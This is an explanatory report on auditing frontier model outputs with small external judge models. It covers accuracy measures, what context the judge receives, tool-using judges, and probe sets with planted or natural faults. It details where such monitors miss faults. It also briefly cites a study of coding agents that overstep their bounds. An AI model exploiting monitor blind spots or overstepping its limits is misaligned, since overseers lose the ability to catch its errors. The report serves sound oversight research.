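# Using a small, calibrated external judge model to audit the outputs of frontier models

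## What a judge model is and how its accuracy is measured

A judge model is a language model that reads another model's output and reports whether something is wrong with it. Companies and researchers use judges where models write more text than people can check. For example, a shop's support assistant, which runs on an expensive frontier model, tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a pair of boots, but the shop's policy allows 30. No employee reads the reply because the assistant writes thousands a day. However, the shop sends each reply, together with the policy, to a second and much cheaper model to check whether the two conflict. The second model flags the conflict, and somebody writes to the customer before she relies on the promise.

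Here, the assistant's model is the generator and the cheaper model is the judge. A flag is the judge's report that a reply is faulty. The source material is whatever the output had to respect, in this case the returns policy. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) also counts instructions, retrieved passages and source articles as source material. Many shops offer 60 days, so the error shows only when the reply is compared with the policy. The shop could have had the generator check its own reply, which is called self-judging, but it chose a small external judge. "External" means that the judge is not the generator. "Small" refers to running cost, and covers anything from a fine-tuned model of a few hundred million parameters to a large laboratory's budget model.

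Auditing live replies differs from running a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually with an answer key, used to produce a score. The shop has no answer key for tomorrow's questions. Most of its replies are also fine, so errors are easy to miss. If 2% are wrong, a reviewer who reads fifty at random has about a one-in-three chance of finding no errors. The shop also needs to find the individual wrong replies, including the one sent to the customer with the boots, because knowing that 2% of replies misstate the policy doesn't help her.

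An auditor can measure how often a judge errs by running it on a set of prompts and responses with trusted labels. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, call such a set a golden set.

The early work on model judges all used models that are now several generations old. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries, and people given the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the first systematic study of what they called "LLM-as-a-judge". They asked GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024),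 in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested CriticGPT, an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family for finding bugs in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught more of these than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. In all three studies, the main judge was about as strong as the models it checked, or stronger.

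### The measures

Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, give a worked example from a search for safety violations. It has two candidate judges and 1,000 responses with known labels, 83 of which are violations. Judge A's results fit in a two-by-two table.

| | Faulty output | Sound output |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 63 | 133 |
| Judge does not flag it | 20 | 784 |

All the usual measures come from these four numbers:

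- The base rate is the share of all outputs that are faulty: 83 of 1,000, or 8.3%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of faulty outputs that the judge flags: 63 of 83, or 76%.
- Specificity is the share of sound outputs that it leaves alone: 784 of 917, or 85%.
- Precision is the share of flags that point to a real fault: 63 of 196, or 32%.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 847 of 1,000, or 85%.
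- Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, here 0.45. The 784 sound outputs that the judge rightly left alone play no part in it.

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single column, so they don't change with the base rate as long as the kinds of fault stay the same. Precision is calculated from both columns, so it falls as faults become rarer.

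These figures treat the verdict as a yes or a no, but many judges can also produce a score. Saunders and colleagues asked their model whether an answer had flaws, then divided the probability it gave to "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Turning such scores into verdicts requires a threshold above which an output is flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates faulty outputs from sound ones without choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of sound outputs flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random faulty output gets a higher suspicion score than a random sound one. Suppose two faulty replies get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The faulty reply has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs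 of a faulty and a sound reply, so the AUROC is 0.83. A score with no information in it gives 0.5.

The choice of measure can decide which judge comes out ahead. Judge B caught only 47 of the 83 violations but raised just 69 false alarms. B scores higher on accuracy (90% against 85%) and on F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), and Collot and colleagues think A is the right choice. They base this on Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. If one generator's true fault rate is 10 points above another's, the rates at which a judge flags them will differ by 10 points times J, so a low J makes real differences between generators harder to see. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that was best at ranking the generators 75.2%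 of the time, against 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

I would not carry that result straight over to the shop.

 

The simulation drew each judge's error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many of its judges were less accurate than a coin flip. Its aim was to rank generators, not to find individual faults. Reviewers read 196 responses if they use Judge A and 116 if they use Judge B. With Judge A, they read 80 more responses and find 16 more violations. Whether that is worth the extra reading depends on how serious a missed violation would be.

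### Why agreement misleads

Most validations of judges report a single figure, the share of items on which the judge and a human rater give the same verdict. This is the judge's accuracy if the human label is treated as correct. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) complain in *Catching One in Five* that reliability is "almost always" reported this way.

A judge that never flags anything would agree with the labels on 92% of Meta's 1,000 responses, more than either A or B, because 917 of the responses are sound. But it would miss all 83 violations, so its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

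Real judges come close to this. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. About 7.5% of the feedback was wrong. Typical specificity was above 96% and typical sensitivity below 25%. (The paper counts sound output as the positive case, so its "true negative rate" is sensitivity here.) At that base rate, a judge with 96% specificity and 25% sensitivity agrees with people about 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest sensitivity, 53.5%, and the lowest specificity, 83.8%. Its agreement would be roughly 82%, so a team that chose its judge by agreement would have rejected the model that caught the most faults.

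Newer models still have this problem. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used a panel of language models to look for faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs. The panel flagged 1.7% of the pairs, although 5.5% were faulty. Even if every flag was right, the panel missed more than two thirds of the faults. *SLMJury* (2026) found the same tendency in small judges. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 60–65% of the errors made by the three best (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B).

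Zhang and colleagues examined a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The judge model's written notes often described such defects, but the developers had never connected the gate to the judge's scores. The failure to flag any conversation therefore reflects the whole checking system and is weak evidence about what the model could detect.

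A judge with high agreement can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. Of every 100 answers, 28 were wrong, and the judge flagged 27 of those. It also flagged about 11 of the 72 right ones. Its sensitivity was 97%, yet its agreement was slightly lower than that of a judge that misses three faults in four.

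Cohen's kappa is the standard attempt at a repair. It subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters flagged at random while keeping their overall rates of flagging. The judge that never flags gets a kappa of zero. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) computed raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the chatbot comparisons from Zheng and colleagues' study. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 points above kappa for every judge. Some of that gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. On an even two-way choice without ties, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.7, but the best judges got about 0.5.

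Kappa also has a problem: it can be low simply because faults are rare. Judge A's kappa is 0.38 on Meta's set, but it would be 0.08 at a base rate of 1% with the same sensitivity and specificity. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their bounds, Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds that almost never occurred, despite high raw agreement. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, with the counts behind them, avoids both problems.

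### "Calibrated" and "probe"

Researchers use "calibrated" in two senses. In the first, calibrating a judge means measuring its error rates on cases with known answers. Jain and colleagues, for example, use a "calibration set" of human-labelled outputs to estimate how often each judge is right. In the second, a judge's scores are calibrated if they behave like probabilities, so that about 80% of replies with a score of 0.8 turn out to be faulty. A judge can have either property without the other. If a judge gave every response in Meta's set a score of 0.083, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 8.3% of the responses are violations, but they would be useless for telling which ones. A judge that answers only yes or no has no scores to calibrate, however well an auditor knows its error rates. From here on, a judge counts as calibrated only if someone has measured its error rates and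 adjusted its scores to match observed fault rates.

"Probe" is more confusing, because its two meanings have little in common. A probe can be a test output that the auditor already knows to be faulty or fault-free. OpenAI's contractors made probes of this kind by inserting bugs, and the annotated errors in *FindTheFlaws* (2025) can be used the same way. In other papers, a probe is a classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares such a classifier with the probability that a judge assigns to "yes", and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains a "probe model" on the hidden layers of the audited model. This kind of probe requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have. In this report, "probe" alone means the known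 test output, and the classifier is always called an "activation probe".

### Why a small judge, and why one from outside

People justify using a small external judge by saying that it is cheap to run and independent of the model it checks. Both claims are hypotheses about how well the audit will work.

In Norman and colleagues' list from April 2026, a million input tokens (the word fragments that models read) cost $5.00 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.15 with GPT-4o-mini, a 33-fold difference. For the price of checking one reply in thirty with the expensive model, the shop could check all of them with the cheap one. It is less clear how much accuracy the shop would lose. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labeled for objective correctness, Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 and GPT-4o-mini had 0.33. But GPT-oss 120B, also priced at $0.15, reached 0.69, so price is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy.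 If a cheap judge raises many false alarms, paying reviewers to check them can also cost more than the judge saves on tokens.

The claim of independence is more interesting but less certain. The argument is that a generator that got the returns policy wrong may get it wrong again when it checks itself, and may also favour its own output, whereas a different model will make different mistakes. An early paper on this idea, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), proposed using a panel of diverse models instead of one large judge. According to *LLM-FACETS* (2026), the panel of smaller models outperformed a single frontier judge at up to seven times lower cost. However, at least part of that test treated crowdsourced votes on chatbot answers as ground truth, so the result may not carry over to finding rare faults.

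More recent evidence, however, suggests that different models tend to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared cheaper decision models with language-model judges. One of the cheaper models made 92 errors on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Three language-model judges repeated its wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. A generator and its judge might share fewer errors than these judges did, but the result is a reason not to assume that two models are independent merely because they have different names. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) avoids that assumption by calling its small judge, phi4-mini, "cross-model" rather than independent, and it pairs the judge's verdicts with human adjudication.

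## What the judge must be shown

The shop's judge could flag the 60-day promise because the shop had sent it the returns policy. Without the policy, even a judge from another company that shared none of the generator's errors would probably have passed the same reply. So an auditor has to decide what to show the judge before choosing one.

### One judgement, step by step

A call to a judge is usually one prompt followed by one reply. The auditor builds the prompt from the output under review and whatever else seems relevant. For the shop's assistant, that could include the customer's message, the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions to the assistant), the returns policy, any documents the assistant retrieved, and the tool trace, which is a log of the assistant's calls to other software and what came back. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write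 the procedure as

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the output, C is everything supplied with it, and ŷ is the verdict. Apart from what the model learned in training, x and C are all the evidence it has.

Auditors fill C in very different ways. In *The RAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents, one judge gets the question, the documents and the answer, and may reply only "Yes" or "No". In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), the judge gets the task instructions and the submission, sometimes with extra criteria, and reasons briefly before its "Yes" or "No". According to Kumar and colleagues, standard judge templates have no slot for the system prompt, the policy or the tools that the generator called. A shop using such a template would leave out the document its assistant had got wrong. Researchers often don't report what they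 showed the judge. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) recommends reporting this and comparing verdicts on the same answers with and without the extra information.

The prompt also contains a rubric, which defines what counts as a fault. Kumar and colleagues tested the rubric's contribution on 166 answers from RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from retrieved passages in which people have marked the errors. Giving the judge the passages accounted for the whole gain in sensitivity. Spelling out the requirements reduced false complaints the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. They arrived at this breakdown after a prediction about a larger set of factors had failed. A longer rubric isn't necessarily better. On a test of instruction following, a taxonomy of 25 fault types raised sensitivity by 7.7 points and the false-alarm rate by 19.

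The verdict can be a yes or no, a severity score (common in audits of code), or a list of complaints that each quote the offending words and cite the evidence against them. Complaints with evidence take more tokens but are much quicker to check. A reviewer who sees "60 days" next to the policy's sentence about 30 days can settle the case in seconds. Requiring citations can also reduce false complaints. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for every complaint, these fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and sensitivity fell by only half a point.

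Finally, the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs, so auditors often run the judge several times and pool the votes. Suppose each run independently flags 60% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones. If one vote out of three is enough for a flag, the judge flags 94% of the faulty outputs and 27% of the sound ones. If it takes two votes, the figures are 65% and 3%. Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real differences between the two rules are smaller. Kumar and colleagues ran their main judge three times per item. They took the majority vote for label verdicts but kept every complaint from all three runs when the judge wrote free text, so their counts of false complaints are higher than a single run would give.

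### The same judge with and without the source

The main experiment in Kumar and colleagues' paper changes only C. A judge reads each output once without the source material ("blind") and once with it ("informed"). The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. On two datasets they also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In one case from RAGTruth, a user asked how much it usually costs to add a storey to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but it replied that the cost could not be determined from them. Without the passages, that reply reads as sensible caution, and the blind judge found nothing wrong with it in any of three runs. When the judge could read the passages, it flagged the reply and cited the range.

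A smarter judge would not have solved this problem. Imagine two versions of the case. In one, the passages don't mention cost, so the reply is right. In the other, they give a price range, so it is wrong. The words of the reply are the same in both, and a blind judge has nothing else to go on, so it flags the reply with the same probability p in each version. Its sensitivity is p and its specificity is 1 − p. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

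(p + 1 − p) / 2 = 0.5

for any value of p, which is what guessing gives. The general form of this argument is a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. If W is the source material, S is what the judge sees and V is its verdict, then I(W; V) ≤ I(W; S), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Thinking harder about S can't put back information that S never contained.

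Real outputs don't come in such neat pairs. Some faults are visible in the text itself, and sometimes the judge's training covered the relevant facts. We can't predict from the argument how badly a blind judge will do in practice, so we need the measurements.

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges with and without the source document on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, where people had labelled whether a document supports each claim. The judges' balanced accuracies were between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Paying for the most expensive judge changed the score without the document by at most 0.022, while supplying the document added about 0.2 for every judge. Three judges are too few to show that no judge could do better without the document, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that.

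On 300 RAGTruth answers, the best judge without the source passages, Opus 4.8, had an F1 of 0.217. With the passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.336 and Opus 4.8 reached 0.476, so the stronger model was worth using on this dataset once it could check answers against the sources. I think someone on a budget should pay for the source material first, then test whether a better judge adds anything.

The gain from the source varied a lot between tasks. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

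| Dataset and task | Source material | Measure | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, checking claims | document | balanced accuracy | 0.575 | 0.795 |
| FRANK, news summaries | article | balanced accuracy | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| HaluEval, question answering | background facts | balanced accuracy | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | background facts | balanced accuracy | 0.614 | 0.639 |
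| HaluEval, summaries | long document | balanced accuracy | 0.689 | 0.700 |
| RAGTruth, answers from passages | retrieved passages | F1 | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| IFEval, following instructions | the instruction | sensitivity | 0.375 | 0.779 |

The sixth dataset, WMT-MQM, consists of translations in which professionals marked the errors. Showing the judge the source sentence lowered its sensitivity by 7 points on translations from English into German and by 11 points on those into Russian. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the source drew the judge's attention to meaning and away from flaws in the German and Russian. The seventh dataset, GSM8K, is a set of arithmetic problems used only in a later experiment on revision.

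These differences roughly depend on where the evidence is. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by how much of the evidence was outside the output. Showing the judge the source lowered its sensitivity by 10 points on average when all the evidence was in the output, and raised it by 21 points when all of it was outside. The long summaries are an exception, because all the evidence was available but the judge apparently couldn't use it at that length.

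A judge can score better without finding more faults. On FRANK, the blind judge flagged 93% of the faulty sentences, but it also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged slightly fewer of the faulty sentences but only 31% of the correct ones, so reviewers would have far fewer false alarms to read.

On RAGTruth, it isn't clear how many more errors the informed judge finds than the blind one, because the answer depends on how complaints are matched to the errors that people marked. When a small language model decided whether a complaint pointed at a marked error, sensitivity was 65% for the blind judge and 91% for the informed one. When any overlap between the words quoted in a complaint and the marked words counted as a match, the figures were 95% and 92%. The overlap method favors a judge that quotes most of the answer as suspicious, which the blind judge tended to do.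 A model from another family agreed with over 90% of the small model's decisions, but no person checked them. The results on LLM-AggreFact and the F1 scores on RAGTruth avoid this problem because they don't use either method.

### Which material helps

Showing the judge more information sometimes made it perform worse. This happened with a correct answer written by a person, which many auditors already have.

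Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a human-written reference summary for each FRANK article. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.769 with the article alone, 0.618 with both the article and the reference, and 0.552 with the reference alone, which was no better than the blind judge's 0.565. Adding the reference removed 82% of the precision gained from the article, probably because an article has many good summaries, which mention different things. If a sentence is true to the article but the reference omits its point, the judge treats the sentence as unsupported. The judge seems to rely on the reference even when it also has the article, perhaps because two short texts are easier to compare.

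References did help when a question had only one right answer. On HaluEval's questions, the judge scored 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the background facts and 0.645 with neither. Part of that gain is almost automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference, but the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers (88% against 85%). *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* also found that judges separated right answers from wrong ones far less clearly when they didn't have the correct answer. For the shop, a reference reply can help the judge check answers to "What is your postcode?" but could mislead it about "Can you help me choose some boots?"

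Giving the judge the wrong source was worse than giving it too much material. When Kumar and colleagues gave it passages from another question, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Sensitivity also rose, from 61% to 76%, but only because the judge flagged more of the text. With the right passages, sensitivity was 92% and there were 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer. Mixing those passages with ten irrelevant documents lowered sensitivity by only 5 points. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports a similar result for safety judges, most of which scored about the same when the prompt included irrelevant information.

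More surprisingly, adding only the user's question to the prompt could make the judge flag more correct answers. On HaluEval, the blind judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it was given the question and the answer, and 20% when it was given only the answer. The question may lead the judge to generate its own answer and flag whatever differs from it. The two prompts were also worded differently, though, so the question may not be the whole cause.

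The judge may need only a small part of the source. Kumar and colleagues gave it the three source sentences closest to each claim, together about 11% of the source, and it kept 98% of its sensitivity (0.908 against 0.927). This is weak evidence that those sentences are enough, because sensitivity was still 0.870 when only they were removed. False complaints are more informative. They rose only from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer with the 11%, but nearly tripled when the relevant sentences were missing. That supports the idea that a shop with a fifty-page policy could send only the relevant paragraphs, although it comes from one run on 166 answers.

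Showing the judge only selected sentences didn't fix the problem with long documents. In one comparison on HaluEval's summaries, the judge scored 0.680 when it saw only the closest sentences and 0.692 when it saw the whole document. Asking the judge to restate the document before giving its verdict lowered its score from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly accurate.

Even relevant source material can contain errors. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 95% of questions correctly when it had the relevant facts, 45% with no material and 33% when the material contained a plausible falsehood. A judge that reads the same false material would have good reason to pass the resulting answers. It can check whether a reply matches the shop's policy document, but not whether that document is last year's version.

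### A judge that only checks entailment

A judge that is given the source may not need to be able to generate text. Kumar and colleagues also tested DeBERTa-v3-large, a much smaller model fine-tuned to decide whether one statement follows from another. On its own it did poorly, finding 64% of the marked errors in RAGTruth. It scored claims that contained an error nearly as high as claims that didn't.

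The small model did much better as part of a larger program. The program splits the answer into claims, uses the model to judge whether each source sentence supports or contradicts each claim, and connects the results in a graph. It then searches the graph for patterns that suggest a fault, such as a claim with no support. On 390 RAGTruth answers, this system found 93% of the marked errors, with 5.6 false complaints per error-free answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same sources, found 92%, with 7.5 false complaints. The comparison relies on the matching method that uses a language model, so the small difference in sensitivity means little, but the system performed comparably to Gemini despite using such a small model.

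The entailment model failed on summaries. On HaluEval it flagged 96% of the faulty summaries and 92% of the correct ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.522. A good summary rewords its source, and the model treated rewording as lack of support. On LLM-AggreFact it reached 0.621, well below the published 0.750 of MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to check claims against documents. So an entailment checker might work for a support assistant that stays close to the policy's wording, but the shop would have to test it again if the assistant started to paraphrase.

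### When the generator acts on the judge's complaints

A false alarm wastes some of a reviewer's time, but it can do more damage if a system sends the judge's complaints straight back to the generator for revision. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to IFEval prompts. The prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, so no judge had to score the results. Two fairly small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, revised their own responses after receiving complaints from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

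Before revision, the responses met 84% of the requirements. Feedback from a judge that had seen only the response lowered this to 70%, while feedback from a judge that had also seen the instruction raised it to 88%. But when the models were told to revise without any feedback, they reached 87%, so the informed judge's advice added very little. With an exact list of the failed requirements, produced by the checking program, they reached 90%.

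With the blind judge's feedback, the models fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. Without feedback, they fixed 98 and broke 56. Of the 331 broken requirements, the judge had wrongly flagged 185 as violated, and the other 146 were side effects of edits to something else. Kumar and colleagues repeated the process on a subset of 300 responses, with fresh feedback each time, and the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

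Few real systems would hide the whole task from a judge, as was done with this blind judge, so Kumar and colleagues also tested a more realistic version. The judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as if these were in a system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as much damage as Gemini when used as a blind judge. It was more useful than Gemini as an informed judge, raising the share of correct answers to HaluEval questions by about 16 points, compared with about 1 for Gemini.

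The effect also depends on the task. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B was the only model that revised its work. Feedback from the blind judge reduced its share of correct solutions from 88% to 85%, while an instruction to revise with no feedback reduced it to 69%. When the task is to follow an instruction, a model can reread it to see whether it missed something, but being told to revise a finished calculation may just suggest that the answer is wrong.

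All of this comes from one paper, whose three authors work at the same company, Hosho. They wrote down 83 predictions before the relevant runs, but stored them in a private repository, so nobody outside can confirm the dates. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the threshold they had set, and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from cybernetics, the theory of control systems, failed. The gap between blind and informed judges appeared with all three models, and the harm from blind feedback with both models they tried, but the results on partial sources, the 25 fault types and repeated revision come from single runs. The datasets were published between 2021 and 2024, apart from the IFEval responses, which came from small open models, so none of these experiments shows how often today's frontier models make mistakes that only the source would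 reveal.

### Judges that can search or run code

So far the auditor has had to know what the judge needs and paste it into the prompt, which isn't always possible. If the shop's assistant writes "I have issued your refund", the evidence is in the payment system. You et al. describe two kinds of missing evidence. The first is the state of something outside the text, such as a file, a database or the result of running a program. The second is a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the judge's memory, such as the current recommended dose of a drug.

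A judge with tools can look for such evidence before it gives a verdict. Most of the 34 tool-using judges that You et al. catalogued by hand could run code or search. Some follow a fixed rule, such as running any code an answer contains. Others search only when the evidence they have looks weak, or use the result of one check to choose the next.

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges web search and a code interpreter. A model first selects the tools that suit the response. The system then runs them and adds the results to the prompt for the final verdict. The judges had to choose the better of two responses, so guessing would score 50%. On long factual answers, the tools raised a GPT-4o judge's score from 63% to 81% with a simple prompt, but only from 78% to 80% with a more elaborate one. Better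 instructions could therefore have produced most of the first improvement at much lower cost.

The tools made a bigger difference on hard programming problems, where they raised the score of GPT-4o with the elaborate prompt from 38% to 72%. Without tools, it had scored below chance because it preferred GPT-4's faulty code to correct solutions from the original dataset, and running the code corrected that. Results on mathematics were mixed. On easy programming tasks, where the judges already scored above 97%, tools lowered the score by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the failures. The system had picked the wrong tool in 9, and in 18 the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

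Small judges can find tools hard to use. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the user wants a letter written in all capitals with at least 40 Os. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, counted 23 Os in a letter that contained 58, and preferred one that wasn't all in capitals. All the evidence was in the text, and a few lines of code would have checked both requirements.

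But giving Qwen3-8B a code interpreter without training it to use one made it less accurate. When it scored responses one at a time, its average accuracy on a set of tasks with checkable answers fell from 61% to 57%. After Xu and colleagues trained it to write and use checking code, it reached about 70%. Training on the same data without the interpreter gave lower accuracy on reasoning and instruction following, so the tool contributed to the gain. With the interpreter, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 62% to 67% without special training, though it got worse at judging code.

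You et al. compared five judges of this more active kind on three shared benchmarks and described the gains as "uneven". Those benchmarks mostly test preferences between responses, so they provide little evidence about cases where a judge has to find something out.

The shop can get some of the benefit without having a small judge choose its own tools. Whenever a reply mentions a refund, ordinary software can look up the order in the payment system and add the record to the judge's prompt. The judge then only has to compare the reply with the record.

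## Testing the judge on outputs with known faults

Once the auditor has decided what the judge will see, it needs to measure how often the judge is wrong. It collects probes, which are outputs whose faults are already known, and runs the judge on them with the same prompt, policy and rubric that it uses on live replies. The estimated sensitivity and specificity depend heavily on where the probes came from.

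### Planted faults

The quickest way to get a faulty output is to add an error to a correct one. The shop takes a real reply that correctly gives customers 30 days to return their boots, changes "30" to "60" and records the change, so it knows exactly what the fault is and where. It can also test the judge on rare but expensive faults, such as a promise to refund twice the price, without waiting for the assistant to make them.

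Auditors often use a language model to insert the faults, but someone has to check the results. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo answer 500 prompts and then alter its own answers to introduce 22 specified types of error, such as a swapped place name, a negated fact or a failure to follow the requested format. Sometimes the model described an error that it hadn't put into the text. Graduate students compared every altered answer with the original, kept 1,884 as faulty, and put changes that deserved no penalty into a separate group. Without such a check, some answers labelled faulty would be sound, and a judge that rightly passed them would be scored as wrong. If one in ten were mislabelled, a perfect judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 90%.

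Planted faults can be too easy to find. If the shop changes "30 days" to "60 days" but leaves "so please send them back within the month" in the next sentence, the judge can spot the contradiction without reading the policy. An assistant that had misread the policy would probably have written a consistent reply.

*FindTheFlaws*, which collects five datasets of annotated errors, used two methods to make planted faults harder to detect. For one dataset, scientists, most of them with doctorates, rewrote flawed model-written solutions to science questions so that a non-expert with internet access might still believe them. For another, GPT-4 inserted bugs into working programs, and the researchers kept only the bugs that made the programs fail test cases and that GPT-4 then missed. This selection makes the bugs unusually hard for GPT-4, and perhaps for related models, to find, so a judge's results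 on them don't measure its sensitivity to ordinary bugs.

### Natural faults marked by experts

Natural faults are mistakes that a generator made without anyone asking it to. They aren't artificial, as planted faults are, but they take more work to collect. If 2% of the shop's replies are wrong, someone must read about 3,000 to find 60 faulty ones. Cases that customers complained about are quicker to collect but leave out errors that customers didn't notice. Cases that the judge flagged last month are also quick to collect, but the judge's sensitivity on them would look like 100% because they leave out everything it missed.

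*FindTheFlaws* includes natural faults in GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions. Its researchers chose 319 questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and two clinicians assessed each answer without seeing the official key. Here is how five judges did on these answers and on two sets with planted faults. (The paper counts correct solutions as the positive case, so the figures are converted.)

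| Judge | Natural faults, medicine: sensitivity / specificity | Planted faults, science: sensitivity / specificity | Planted faults, mostly mathematics: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78% / 100% | 96% / 56% | 99% / 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% / 95% | 92% / 58% | 95% / 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% / 94% | 96% / 38% | 94% / 53% |
| GPT-4o | 48% / 98% | 75% / 66% | 82% / 71% |
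| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% / 100% | 68% / 54% | 85% / 65% |

Every judge caught a larger share of the planted faults than of the natural ones, but that doesn't prove that planting made them easier to catch. The subjects differ, and the medical questions were ones that had misled a strong model. The judges also flagged solutions more readily on the planted sets, including many more sound ones. Still, sensitivity measured on one set can be a poor guide to sensitivity on another. An auditor who tested Llama only on the mathematics would expect it to miss about one fault in seven, but it missed three in four on the medical answers.

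Expert labels also contain errors. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet in 97 of the 319 cases neither chose the answer in the official key, and the researchers excluded those cases from the results above. When the researchers scored a single clinician as a judge, sensitivity was 44% and specificity 92%. In another dataset, experts in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban marked 4,843 sentences individually and disagreed on about 18%, which the researchers also excluded. Dropping disputed cases makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the borderline outputs, where a judge would probably make most of its mistakes.

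Labeling more items is sometimes a better use of money than hiring more experts per item. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, based on ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness. One to five raters per item were often too few for reproducible comparisons between models, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten. But to check only whether a model agreed with the majority, the best plan was to label many items with a few raters each. A probe set with yes-or-no labels is closer to this majority case. For a plain question such as whether a reply contradicts the returns policy, one careful reader, with a second for doubtful cases, may be enough.

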